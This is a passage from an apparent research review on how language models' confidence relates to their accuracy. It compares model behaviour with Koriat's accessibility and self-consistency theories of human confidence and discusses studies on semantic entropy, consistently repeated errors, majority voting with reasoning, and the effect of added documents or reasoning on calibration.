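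*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found no bias towards famous names in newer models either. Each question gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had to choose between the two names. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 per cent of the 2,925 questions, so an error did not always mean choosing the more famous name. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, for example, chose wrongly on 8.2 per cent of these questions and 13.5 per cent of the others. Models have more information about famous scientists, which may make it easier to recognise that the added fact rules them out.

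### Confidence in the chosen option

Abdallah and colleagues also measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. This probability was about the same for little-known and well-known choices, although the well-known ones were nearly always wrong. Confidence therefore did not reflect these errors, but it also did not increase with how well known the choice was.

The correlations between confidence and the popularity of the chosen option make it less likely that the frequent errors hid an effect of popularity. On MuSiQue, the correlation we calculate averages .04 across the 22 models when the wrong options are random, −.10 when they are popular and .16 when they are obscure. If popularity raised confidence much, all three should be clearly positive. Instead, the correlation is negative when popular choices are wrong and positive when they tend to be right, so confidence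 seems to depend slightly on correctness and hardly at all on popularity.

Multiple-choice questions may be poorly suited to detecting an effect of retrieval, because all four options are in the prompt and the model does not have to retrieve the answer. The probability it assigns to the letter A or B need not depend on how easily it could have produced the name beside that letter.

The researchers propose a correction, PopDebias, that reduces each option's probability in proportion to its popularity. When the wrong options were popular, it raised average accuracy from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent. But the right answer in that version is always the least popular option, so always choosing the least popular option would score 100 per cent, even without reading the question. On EntityQuestions, the correction raised Falcon-7B's accuracy from 27.4 to 81.4 per cent. Falcon-7B had scored close to chance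 and is very unlikely to have stored that many answers, so most of the gain must come from how the researchers built the questions. The average gain was 7 percentage points with random wrong options and 2.5 with less popular ones.

PopDebias treats an answer's fame as a reason to doubt it, which helps when researchers have made the right answer obscure. In Ni and colleagues' correction, by contrast, a network learned from ordinary questions to treat a strong link between subject and answer as a sign that the answer is correct.

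### Volume or frequency

The evidence for an effect of volume therefore depends on Ni and colleagues' correlations with co-occurrence, and co-occurrence is closer to ease than to volume. They also note that their findings do not establish a cause. Word frequency alone can explain the findings, since a director's name that often appears near a film's title is a likely continuation of that title.

Wang and colleagues tested this mechanism by training small models on biographies of invented people. They controlled how often a surname went with a particular attribute, such as a birth city. The surname determined the attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise they drew it at random. Each person had six attributes and appeared in 50 texts whatever the value of $\rho$, so the amount of material about each person stayed the same.

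As $\rho$ rose, answer probability and several other measures became much worse at detecting wrong answers. Larger models, of up to about a billion parameters, were no better at recalling facts or declining to answer when $\rho$ was high. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unknown people also worked less well at high $\rho$, because a familiar surname prompted the answer that usually went with it, even when the person was unknown.

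The experiment shows that a frequent pairing can produce confident errors without any additional material. Hu and colleagues likewise attribute their models' errors to strong associations between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. However, they could not inspect the training data, and their mathematical argument assumes that the question does not change the relative weight of the two candidates. Under that assumption, the model favors the more frequent association regardless of the question.

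Koriat's theory is compatible with all of this, since frequent pairings are one reason an answer comes to mind easily. In these data, ease of recall and how often the words occur together predict the same results. Stated confidence slightly favors the accessibility view, because frequency does not directly explain why GPT-5 gives strongly linked answers higher confidence ratings. But the model may have learned to rate answers partly by their probability, and neither Ni's team nor Abdallah's varied how much other material a question brings up while keeping its link to the answer fixed.

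## Agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence

A model that strongly associates a film with the wrong director may name him every time someone asks, and sample agreement then assigns full confidence to the wrong answer. Test 2 checks whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones on questions like this. It should if the strict self-evaluation view is correct, but not if the accessibility view is.

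### From repeated answers to semantic entropy

To calculate semantic entropy, researchers group a model's repeated answers to a question by meaning. Two answers go in the same group only if a second language model judges that each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together, but "a city in France" goes in a different group because it doesn't imply "Paris".

If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

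$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The three terms are then 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and their sum is the entropy, 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and higher entropy means lower confidence.

| Groups among ten answers | Sample agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
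| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |

Sample agreement depends only on the size of the largest group, while entropy also reflects how widely the other answers spread. Neither measure takes the correct answer into account, so ten wrong answers of "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital have the same entropy, 0, as ten correct answers of "Canberra".

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It became widely known when *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Nature*. According to the medical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on individual token probabilities.

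Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run would probably produce a different one. Their research group, OATML, notes in the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, although different errors may have different causes. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

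### Koriat's self-consistency model

People's confidence in an answer also seems to follow agreement, in this case among the thoughts that lead to it. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that someone choosing between two answers draws a handful of considerations from memory, such as facts, associations and hunches. On this account, they choose the answer that most of these favour, and the larger the majority, the more confident they are. Their confidence is in effect an estimate of how likely they would be to make the same choice again.

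Koriat assumes that people draw about seven considerations at random from a pool that they share with others of similar experience. Suppose that 70 per cent of the pool for Australia's capital favours Sydney. The chance that at least four of the seven do so is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{7-k} \approx 0.87$$

so 87 per cent of people choose Sydney. We calculate that on average 74 per cent of their considerations support their choice. The 13 per cent who choose Canberra have only 61 per cent on their side, so the people who are right should be less confident. For the capital of France, the same process makes those who are right more confident, because most of the pool favours Paris.

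Koriat tested this with data from an experiment in which 41 people answered 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether Judy Garland or Greta Garbo played Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. He had deliberately included many misleading questions. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 50 to 100 per cent. Their ratings averaged 70.9 when they chose the majority's answer and 64.6 when they chose the other. The gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was .47 on questions where the majority was right, but −.24 where the majority was wrong.

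The accessibility view predicts this reversal in test 2, and it occurred in people's confidence in answers they had already given. Koriat's 1995 reversal concerned the feeling of knowing, which did not depend on whether a question tended to prompt few or many different wrong answers. Agreement may matter only once people have weighed the options.

When the participants later answered the questions again, they repeated 95 per cent of the choices for which their confidence had been above their own median, and 74 per cent of the rest. On a subset of 36 questions, their average confidence was 12.4 points higher than their accuracy but 12.8 points lower than their repetition rate. Koriat concludes that people are overconfident partly because they judge how reliably they would choose an answer, while researchers check whether it is true. The repetition rate may be too high, though, because some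 participants probably remembered their first answers.

An unpublished study from 1981 is the closest human counterpart to sampling a model repeatedly. Three students matched 84 pairs of foreign words with their English translations on 20 occasions, usually on successive days. Each student was more confident on average when she gave her usual answer to an item than when she gave her less frequent one. The differences for the three students were 1.9, 3.6 and 5.6 points.

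Agreement does not account for all of people's confidence. In Koriat's model, the more strongly the pool favours one answer, the less confident the few people who choose the other should be. But across the general-knowledge questions, confidence in the majority answer and confidence in the minority answer were positively correlated (.69), so some questions apparently make people confident whichever answer they choose. Koriat attributes this to accessibility, and suggests that bringing more considerations to mind works like having a larger sample in statistics. He did not count the considerations in this experiment, so the evidence is indirect. The effect does not seem to come from speed, because people were no faster on questions with more familiar content (5.17 seconds) than on those with less familiar content (5.01 seconds).

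Sample agreement in language models does not capture this second factor. Researchers decide how many answers to draw, and ten identical answers score 1.0 whether the model has one association with the topic or fifty. Studies have found that people's confidence follows agreement, and Koriat (2024) still argues that confidence monitors the reliability of choices rather than their accuracy directly. In a model, however, sample agreement is the confidence score by definition, so researchers need a separate measure, such as P(True), to learn whether the model's own judgement follows agreement.

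### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded each model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They called every other wrong answer inconsistent.

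They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions and the SciQ science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Checking whether repeated answers agree therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

This finding does not depend on how well any detector works, but it has other possible explanations. Larger models may vary their answers less in general, which would turn some inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. When the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the true answer is counted as making a self-consistent error, and better models would do this more often.

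Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate right answers from each kind of error, using equal numbers of the two kinds. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ were:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Answer probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.908 | 0.729 |
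| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.925 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy falls from one of the best methods to slightly worse than guessing. Much of that fall follows from how the researchers selected the errors. They chose self-consistent errors because the answers did not vary, so each has an entropy of zero. No right answer can have a lower entropy than that. It can only tie, if the model repeats it every time, or lose. If $s$ is the share of right answers that the model always repeats, then

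$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{s}{2} \leq 0.5$$

If a model gave the same answer every time on 80 per cent of the questions it got right, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.40 on self-consistent errors, however well it worked on ordinary questions. The selection also raises the score for inconsistent errors, because their entropy is above zero by definition. Two of the eight results for self-consistent errors, 0.522 and 0.543, are slightly above the limit of 0.5, so the entropy calculation must have differed in some detail from the procedure that selected the errors.

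The results for the other methods are more informative, though the selection affects them too. A model that gives the same answer 16 times must assign it a high probability, so selecting self-consistent errors also selects wrong answers with a high answer probability. The selection affects P(True) and the probes less directly. Across four models and both sets of questions, P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors, and probes trained on the same set scored between 0.75 and 0.86. A model's activations can therefore help identify an error even when its answer never changes.

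These scores do not settle test 2. P(True) always scored above 0.5, which counts against the simplest accessibility account, but for some models it scored too close to 0.5 to fit the strict self-evaluation view. Also, Koriat compared right and wrong answers within a set of misleading questions, whereas Tan and colleagues compared wrong answers on some questions with right answers on others. A method could therefore do well on their test by recognising which questions are difficult.

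### Choosing questions without circularity

Koriat avoided this kind of circularity in his 1995 study by using different people's responses for selection and measurement. He scored each question's accessibility by how many students answered it, then examined the confidence of those who had not answered it, so the scoring did not guarantee higher confidence on the more accessible questions.

For a similar test on language models, researchers could find questions to which several models tend to give the same wrong answer. Before a different model answers those questions, they would ask it how likely it is to know each answer. Drawing a second batch of answers from the tested model would not solve the problem, because a model that has repeated an error 16 times will probably repeat it in the next 16.

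### Checking answers with a second model

Other models are also useful for catching errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6 per cent led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They trained a probe on the second model's activations and combined its estimate with that of the first model's probe:

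$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

Here $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{second}}$ are the two probes' estimates of how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ using separate validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.866. With probes trained and tested on the same set of questions, the AUROC rose by 0.015 to 0.082 for all four models on both sets.

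The second model might help because it knows more or because it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues tried four second models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Second probe alone | Both probes | Weight of second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
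| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The two large models' greater knowledge seems to explain most of the improvement, since their probes do almost as well alone as in combination. The two small models' probes are slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own, yet adding them still helps. The small models may contain information that Qwen2.5-7B lacks, but averaging two imperfect probes can also cancel out some of their noise.

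The overlap of 9.6 per cent probably makes models' errors look more independent than they are. Llama-3.1-70B is five times as large as Qwen2.5-14B and may know the answers to many of the questions the smaller model gets wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. A second model should help most with errors peculiar to the first and least with misconceptions common in the text both learned from.

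People share many of their errors too. When Koriat divided his 41 participants into two groups, the proportions choosing the majority answer to each question correlated at .69 between the groups. So asking another person is a weak check on the answer to a question like the one about Australia's capital.

### Wrong answers coincide more after reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined how this affects agreement among wrong answers. The study's collision index is the chance that two wrong answers, drawn at random from a model's answers to one problem, are the same:

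$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the problem and $n_a$ is how many of them give the answer $a$. If a model gives six wrong answers, of which four are "12", one is "15" and one is "20", the index is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$.

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training, so comparing the two types cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi therefore used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, and kept the weights, prompts and sampling settings the same. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME and AMC (mathematics problems with open answers), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions with four options) and MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects with ten options).

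| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. But the comparisons involve only two models and the same five benchmarks, so that figure overstates the evidence, as Althoubi acknowledges. Six of the ten differences are statistically reliable individually.

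Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong. Without reasoning, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 25 with reasoning. Wrong answers might agree more often on those 25 because of the problems themselves rather than the reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. One comparison had too few such problems, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124 compared with 0.133 in the full analysis.

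Repeated answers to a multiple-choice question can agree partly because of where an option appears in the list. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the order of the options changed. The mathematics problems have no options, so option order cannot explain the increase there.

Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers to MATH-500 from 522 to 339 for the 8B model. This drop is weaker evidence than the collision index, because a model that solves more problems will give fewer different answers even if its errors are as varied as before.

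### Why voting does not suffer much

In machine learning, "self-consistency" usually means asking a model the same question several times and using the most common answer. If reasoning makes wrong answers coincide, this majority vote should help reasoning models less, and at first sight it does. Using eight answers instead of one raised accuracy on MATH-500 by an average of 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning.

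However, the reasoning models already got about 95 to 96 per cent of the problems right, so they had less room to improve. Althoubi adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the largest possible gain:

$$\frac{\text{acc}_8 - \text{acc}_1}{1 - \text{acc}_1}$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of a single answer and $\text{acc}_8$ that of a vote among eight. The result is 0.25 for both groups.

The effect of coinciding errors seems to disappear because reasoning also prevents many of them. A vote is mainly at risk when fewer than half of the answers to a problem are right. In the comparisons within the Qwen3 models, reasoning cut the share of such problems from an average of 36.9 per cent to 13.6 per cent. On these problems, the vote still produced the right answer 9.8 per cent of the time with reasoning, compared with 14.4 per cent without it. We would expect a difference in this direction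 if coinciding errors harm voting, but it is not statistically reliable.

Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8B model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. On the other four benchmarks together, it was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without. These scores are still good, and they fit Koriat's claim that consistency is usually a useful guide because people's consistent answers are mostly right.

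Low scores on multiple-choice questions need more careful interpretation, because no confidence measure can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is $a$ and the chance of guessing correctly is $c$, it knows a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers, and the highest AUROC it can reach is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

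Gemma-3-12B got 38.6 per cent of the GPQA-Diamond questions right, where guessing would give 25 per cent. This implies that it answered about 18 per cent without guessing, so its highest possible AUROC was 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is poor but much closer to that maximum than to 1. An AUROC near 0.5 can therefore result from guessing, whereas test 2 requires questions on which the model tends towards a wrong answer.

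### Giving confident answers more votes

If a model's confidence contained information about correctness that agreement does not, giving more weight to confident answers should improve on a plain majority vote over repeated answers. Althoubi tested six measures as weights, including answer probability, the length of the reasoning and a probe's score, as well as a combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 tests. After correction for the number of tests, none showed a reliable improvement over the plain vote. Without that correction, five reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

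Despite this result, the measures may still contain some information. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5 per cent of cases, so there was little room for improvement. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 per cent of the time, and on MATH-500 it raised accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points on average. Any benefit from this kind of weighting is very small. A strict check of correctness should have done better, because it would give a right answer more weight even when most of the other answers were wrong.

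Althoubi reports that a high answer probability predicted correct answers from the 8B model when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on. This is based on the weight of answer probability in the combination of six measures, which changed from positive to negative. The other five measures included agreement, so the negative weight need not mean that a high answer probability predicts errors on its own. It may mean only that, among answers with similar values on those five measures, the ones with higher probability were more often wrong.

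### How much a fixed preference explains

Zhang and colleagues examined two possible sources of agreement on a wrong answer. A model may tend to give that answer to a particular question, so that it appears often in independent samples. Or the answers in a batch may agree more than that tendency alone would produce.

To separate the two, they took batches of 32 or 50 answers in which the most common answer was wrong. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from other batches of answers to it, then simulated new batches in which every answer was an independent draw from those preferences. Their main result is the ratio

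$$\phi = \frac{\text{agreement in simulated wrong batches}}{\text{agreement in real wrong batches}}$$

If on average 80 per cent of the answers agree in the real batches and 72 per cent in the simulated ones, $\phi$ is 0.9, so a fixed preference accounts for 90 per cent of the agreement.

| Models | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

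Estimated preferences for particular answers do not fully explain why wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models agree, especially on AIME, but differences between prompts may explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people on a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts, while the open-weight models all followed one fixed procedure. A model may prefer one answer under one student's prompt and another under the next, so preferences estimated from one batch would fit another poorly. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between batches, their simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the agreement observed on AIME.

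The values near 1 for the open-weight models are almost inevitable, because a model's repeated answers to the same prompt under the same settings are independent draws from the same probabilities. A fixed preference must therefore reproduce the agreement between answers, apart from estimation errors. Zhang and colleagues show that these errors are enough to explain the values slightly above 1.

Collecting more answers to the same prompt therefore only measures the model's preference more precisely. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the wrong one 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 11 of its answers is wrong 92 per cent of the time, and a vote among 51 is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. Althoubi cites a study by Bahuguna in which majority voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on 56.6 and 65.7 per cent of the GPQA-Diamond questions.

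## Whether more reasoning, documents or training raises confidence without accuracy

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges (eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students) a young man's life history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about him and rated their confidence. Between the first and last instalments, their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 26 to 28 per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent. The judges may have grown more confident partly because they answered the same questions four times. But the accessibility view predicts this result if the extra material brought more to mind without helping them answer.

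Test 3 is for the same effect in language models. Researchers can add material by putting documents in the prompt, by having the model reason before it answers, or by training it on new facts. Any of these can also make answers more accurate, so researchers must measure accuracy alongside confidence.

### Adding passages to the prompt

Chatbots often answer using documents that a search system has added to the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how such documents affect stated confidence. In their controlled experiment, each question came with a passage that supported the right answer, alone or with two others. The extra passages contradicted the right answer, discussed the topic without answering the question, or were unrelated to the question. They ran the experiment on two models with eight billion parameters, using two sets of questions.

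Average confidence rose when the researchers added two related passages or two irrelevant ones, but the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With related passages, AUROC fell by 4.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7 per cent for a DeepSeek model. With irrelevant passages, it fell by 8.6 and 15.7 per cent.

The accessibility view predicts the effect of the related passages but not of the irrelevant ones, which add nothing about the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra information of any kind gives models "false certainty". Another possibility is that the passage with the answer stands out more next to two that obviously don't contain one. Because that passage was always in the prompt, the models' confidence mostly reflected how well they had read it rather than what they remembered.

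Contradictory passages harmed calibration most, but confidence stayed at about the same level as with the correct passage alone. If confidence depended only on the amount of material, two contradictory passages should have raised it as much as two related ones. The conflict apparently limited the models' confidence somewhat, but not nearly enough.

Liu and colleagues also tested four models with passages that a search system had found on Wikipedia. Every model's average calibration error was above 0.4. But without a comparison in which the models answered from memory, it is unclear how much of the overconfidence came from the documents.

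*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed context step by step instead of adding it. Accuracy and confidence both fell, but confidence fell much more slowly. On one subset of questions, accuracy dropped to 5 per cent while confidence was still at 52 per cent. Confidence therefore responds to the loss of relevant text, but much less than it should. The removed text contained information needed for the answers, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its usefulness.

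### The effect of length alone

Irrelevant passages might raise confidence just by making the prompt longer. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested this by putting text from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems. The researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had already written, cut off the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. The table shows the percentage of solutions that received the highest confidence rating. Within each column, only the text before the problem differs.

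| Text before the problem | Reasoning written without Shakespeare | Reasoning written with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 41.2 |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0 | 48.2 |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4 | 85.4 |

Neither the accessibility view nor the familiarity view explains this increase, because Shakespeare's plays contain nothing about a mathematics problem and do not repeat its terms. A strict check of correctness would not produce the increase either, because the solution was the same each time.

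In separate tests of five other models on two sets of difficult problems, accuracy with the added text fell in nine of ten comparisons and stayed the same in the tenth. gpt-oss-120b had the largest drop, from 78.3 to 57.6 per cent on science questions. These tests did not measure confidence, so the evidence that confidence rises comes from different models than the evidence that accuracy falls.

The models also reasoned less. On olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 tokens of reasoning without Shakespeare and 16,415 with it. When Qwen3-32B continued the same nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases without Shakespeare and 46 per cent with 16,000 tokens of it. The models were therefore more confident after less reasoning about the problem. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that models' self-checks work poorly in unusual contexts.

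Length does not affect confidence in every setting. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of Greek exam questions, shows almost no correlation between question length and the model's confidence. But exam questions are far shorter than 16,000 tokens, and longer questions may also differ in difficulty. The Shakespeare experiment is better evidence about length because it keeps the problem the same. The experiment also shows why test 3 needs a control prompt of equal length.

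### Related text, right and wrong

Fu and colleagues, whose yes/no measure of the feeling of knowing appeared earlier, come closer to test 3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it could answer a question. Then, before each of 1,460 trivia questions, they added a few related or unrelated words or sentences, excluding any text that contained the right answer.

| Added text | Mean judgement (0 to 1) | Accuracy (%) |
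|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6 |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 51.0 |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 39.7 |

Related words raised the judgement slightly, but they also raised accuracy by seven percentage points, so some increase in confidence was justified. Incorrect related sentences, however, raised the judgement by 0.173, more than any other text, although accuracy fell by about one point. The model was also more confident after incorrect sentences than after correct ones, even though its accuracy was 11 points lower.

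This is the best evidence so far that related material can raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate, as the accessibility view predicts. It counts against the view that confidence comes from a strict check of correctness. However, related text probably also repeats or resembles terms in the question, so familiarity could explain part of the increase. The exclusion rule may also have contributed, because it kept correct sentences from naming the right answer but allowed incorrect ones to name a wrong answer. The model may have become more confident because it had a definite candidate rather than because it had more material.

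Unrelated text sharply lowered the model's judgement, whereas it raised confidence in the other two experiments. Fu and colleagues asked for a judgement before the answer, while Liu's team asked for confidence in an answer and Rodionov's for confidence in a partial solution. Fu's team had also trained their model to judge questions without added text, so unrelated text may have confused it. But related text was just as new to the model and did not lower its judgements, so the content clearly mattered.

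### Reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

A model that reasons before answering adds its own material about the question. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models with and without reasoning on more than 15,000 questions from 57 subjects. It measured the probability each model gave to the letter of its chosen option.

All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration error increased in five models (from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, for example) and fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On questions where a model chose the same option before and after reasoning, calibration error rose in all seven, so reasoning raised confidence even when it did not change the answer.

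The larger increase for wrong answers is less worrying than it sounds, because right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise. If reasoning halves the distance between each probability and 1, a right answer at 0.90 moves to 0.95 and a wrong one at 0.70 moves to 0.85. The wrong answer gains three times as much, but the answers stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

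The measure also means something different when a model reasons before answering. If the model has just written an argument for option b, "b" is the likely next letter whether or not the argument is sound. In one of the study's examples, a model had to say which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrongly reasoned that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception. Its confidence was about ten percentage points higher than without reasoning, even though the reasoning did not support the choice.

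Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by using stated confidence. They ran two older reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Where more effort made the models much more accurate, it also improved their calibration. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose by much more.

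Their most useful result concerns questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the mean confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude, so the extra reasoning made the models more confident without making them right. This fits the accessibility view, but the effect is small for Claude. Without the matching figure for questions the models always got right, it is unclear whether the models' confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones or just rose on all questions.

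### When reasoning improves confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, which compared six reasoning models with similar models without extended reasoning on six sets of questions. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57.0 against 64.0 per cent), but it had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643) and a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

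Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in whether they reason. The exception is Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning, so comparing its two modes should best isolate the effect of reasoning. However, that comparison is unreliable because all 16 figures printed for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, and one set is probably a copying error.

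Two further experiments do not depend on that comparison. In the first, Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three examples of extended reasoning to imitate. On trivia questions, this raised the ordinary GLM-4's AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3 to 80.0 per cent. In the second, they stopped models at successive points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. The reasoning models' ratings became steadily more accurate as their reasoning went on, whereas the ordinary models' showed no consistent improvement.

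The researchers then edited the reasoning of one model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and asked it for a new answer and rating.

| Reasoning the model could read | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
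| None | 69.7 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Deleting alternatives and backtracking shortened the reasoning but seems to have made the model more confident. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so with the original reasoning it was at most 0.727 + 0.042, or about 0.77. If the model was overconfident throughout after the deletion, its mean confidence was 0.731 + 0.161, or about 0.89.

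This counts against the idea that confidence simply rises with volume. Most of the deleted passages did not support the final answer, so a larger share of the remaining ones did. Koriat's self-consistency model would predict higher confidence in that case. The same process could explain why more effort raised o3-mini's confidence in its persistent errors, if the extra reasoning mostly added support for the answer it already favoured.

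Reasoning length alone explains little about a model's confidence. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* also found no consistent link between changes in reasoning length and changes in confidence. *U-Space* (2026) kept the answers to 24 factual questions the same and padded the reasoning before them with increasing amounts of irrelevant counting. As the padding grew, two measures of uncertainty moved in opposite directions because they combine information from the text differently. An apparent effect of length may therefore depend on how researchers calculate confidence.

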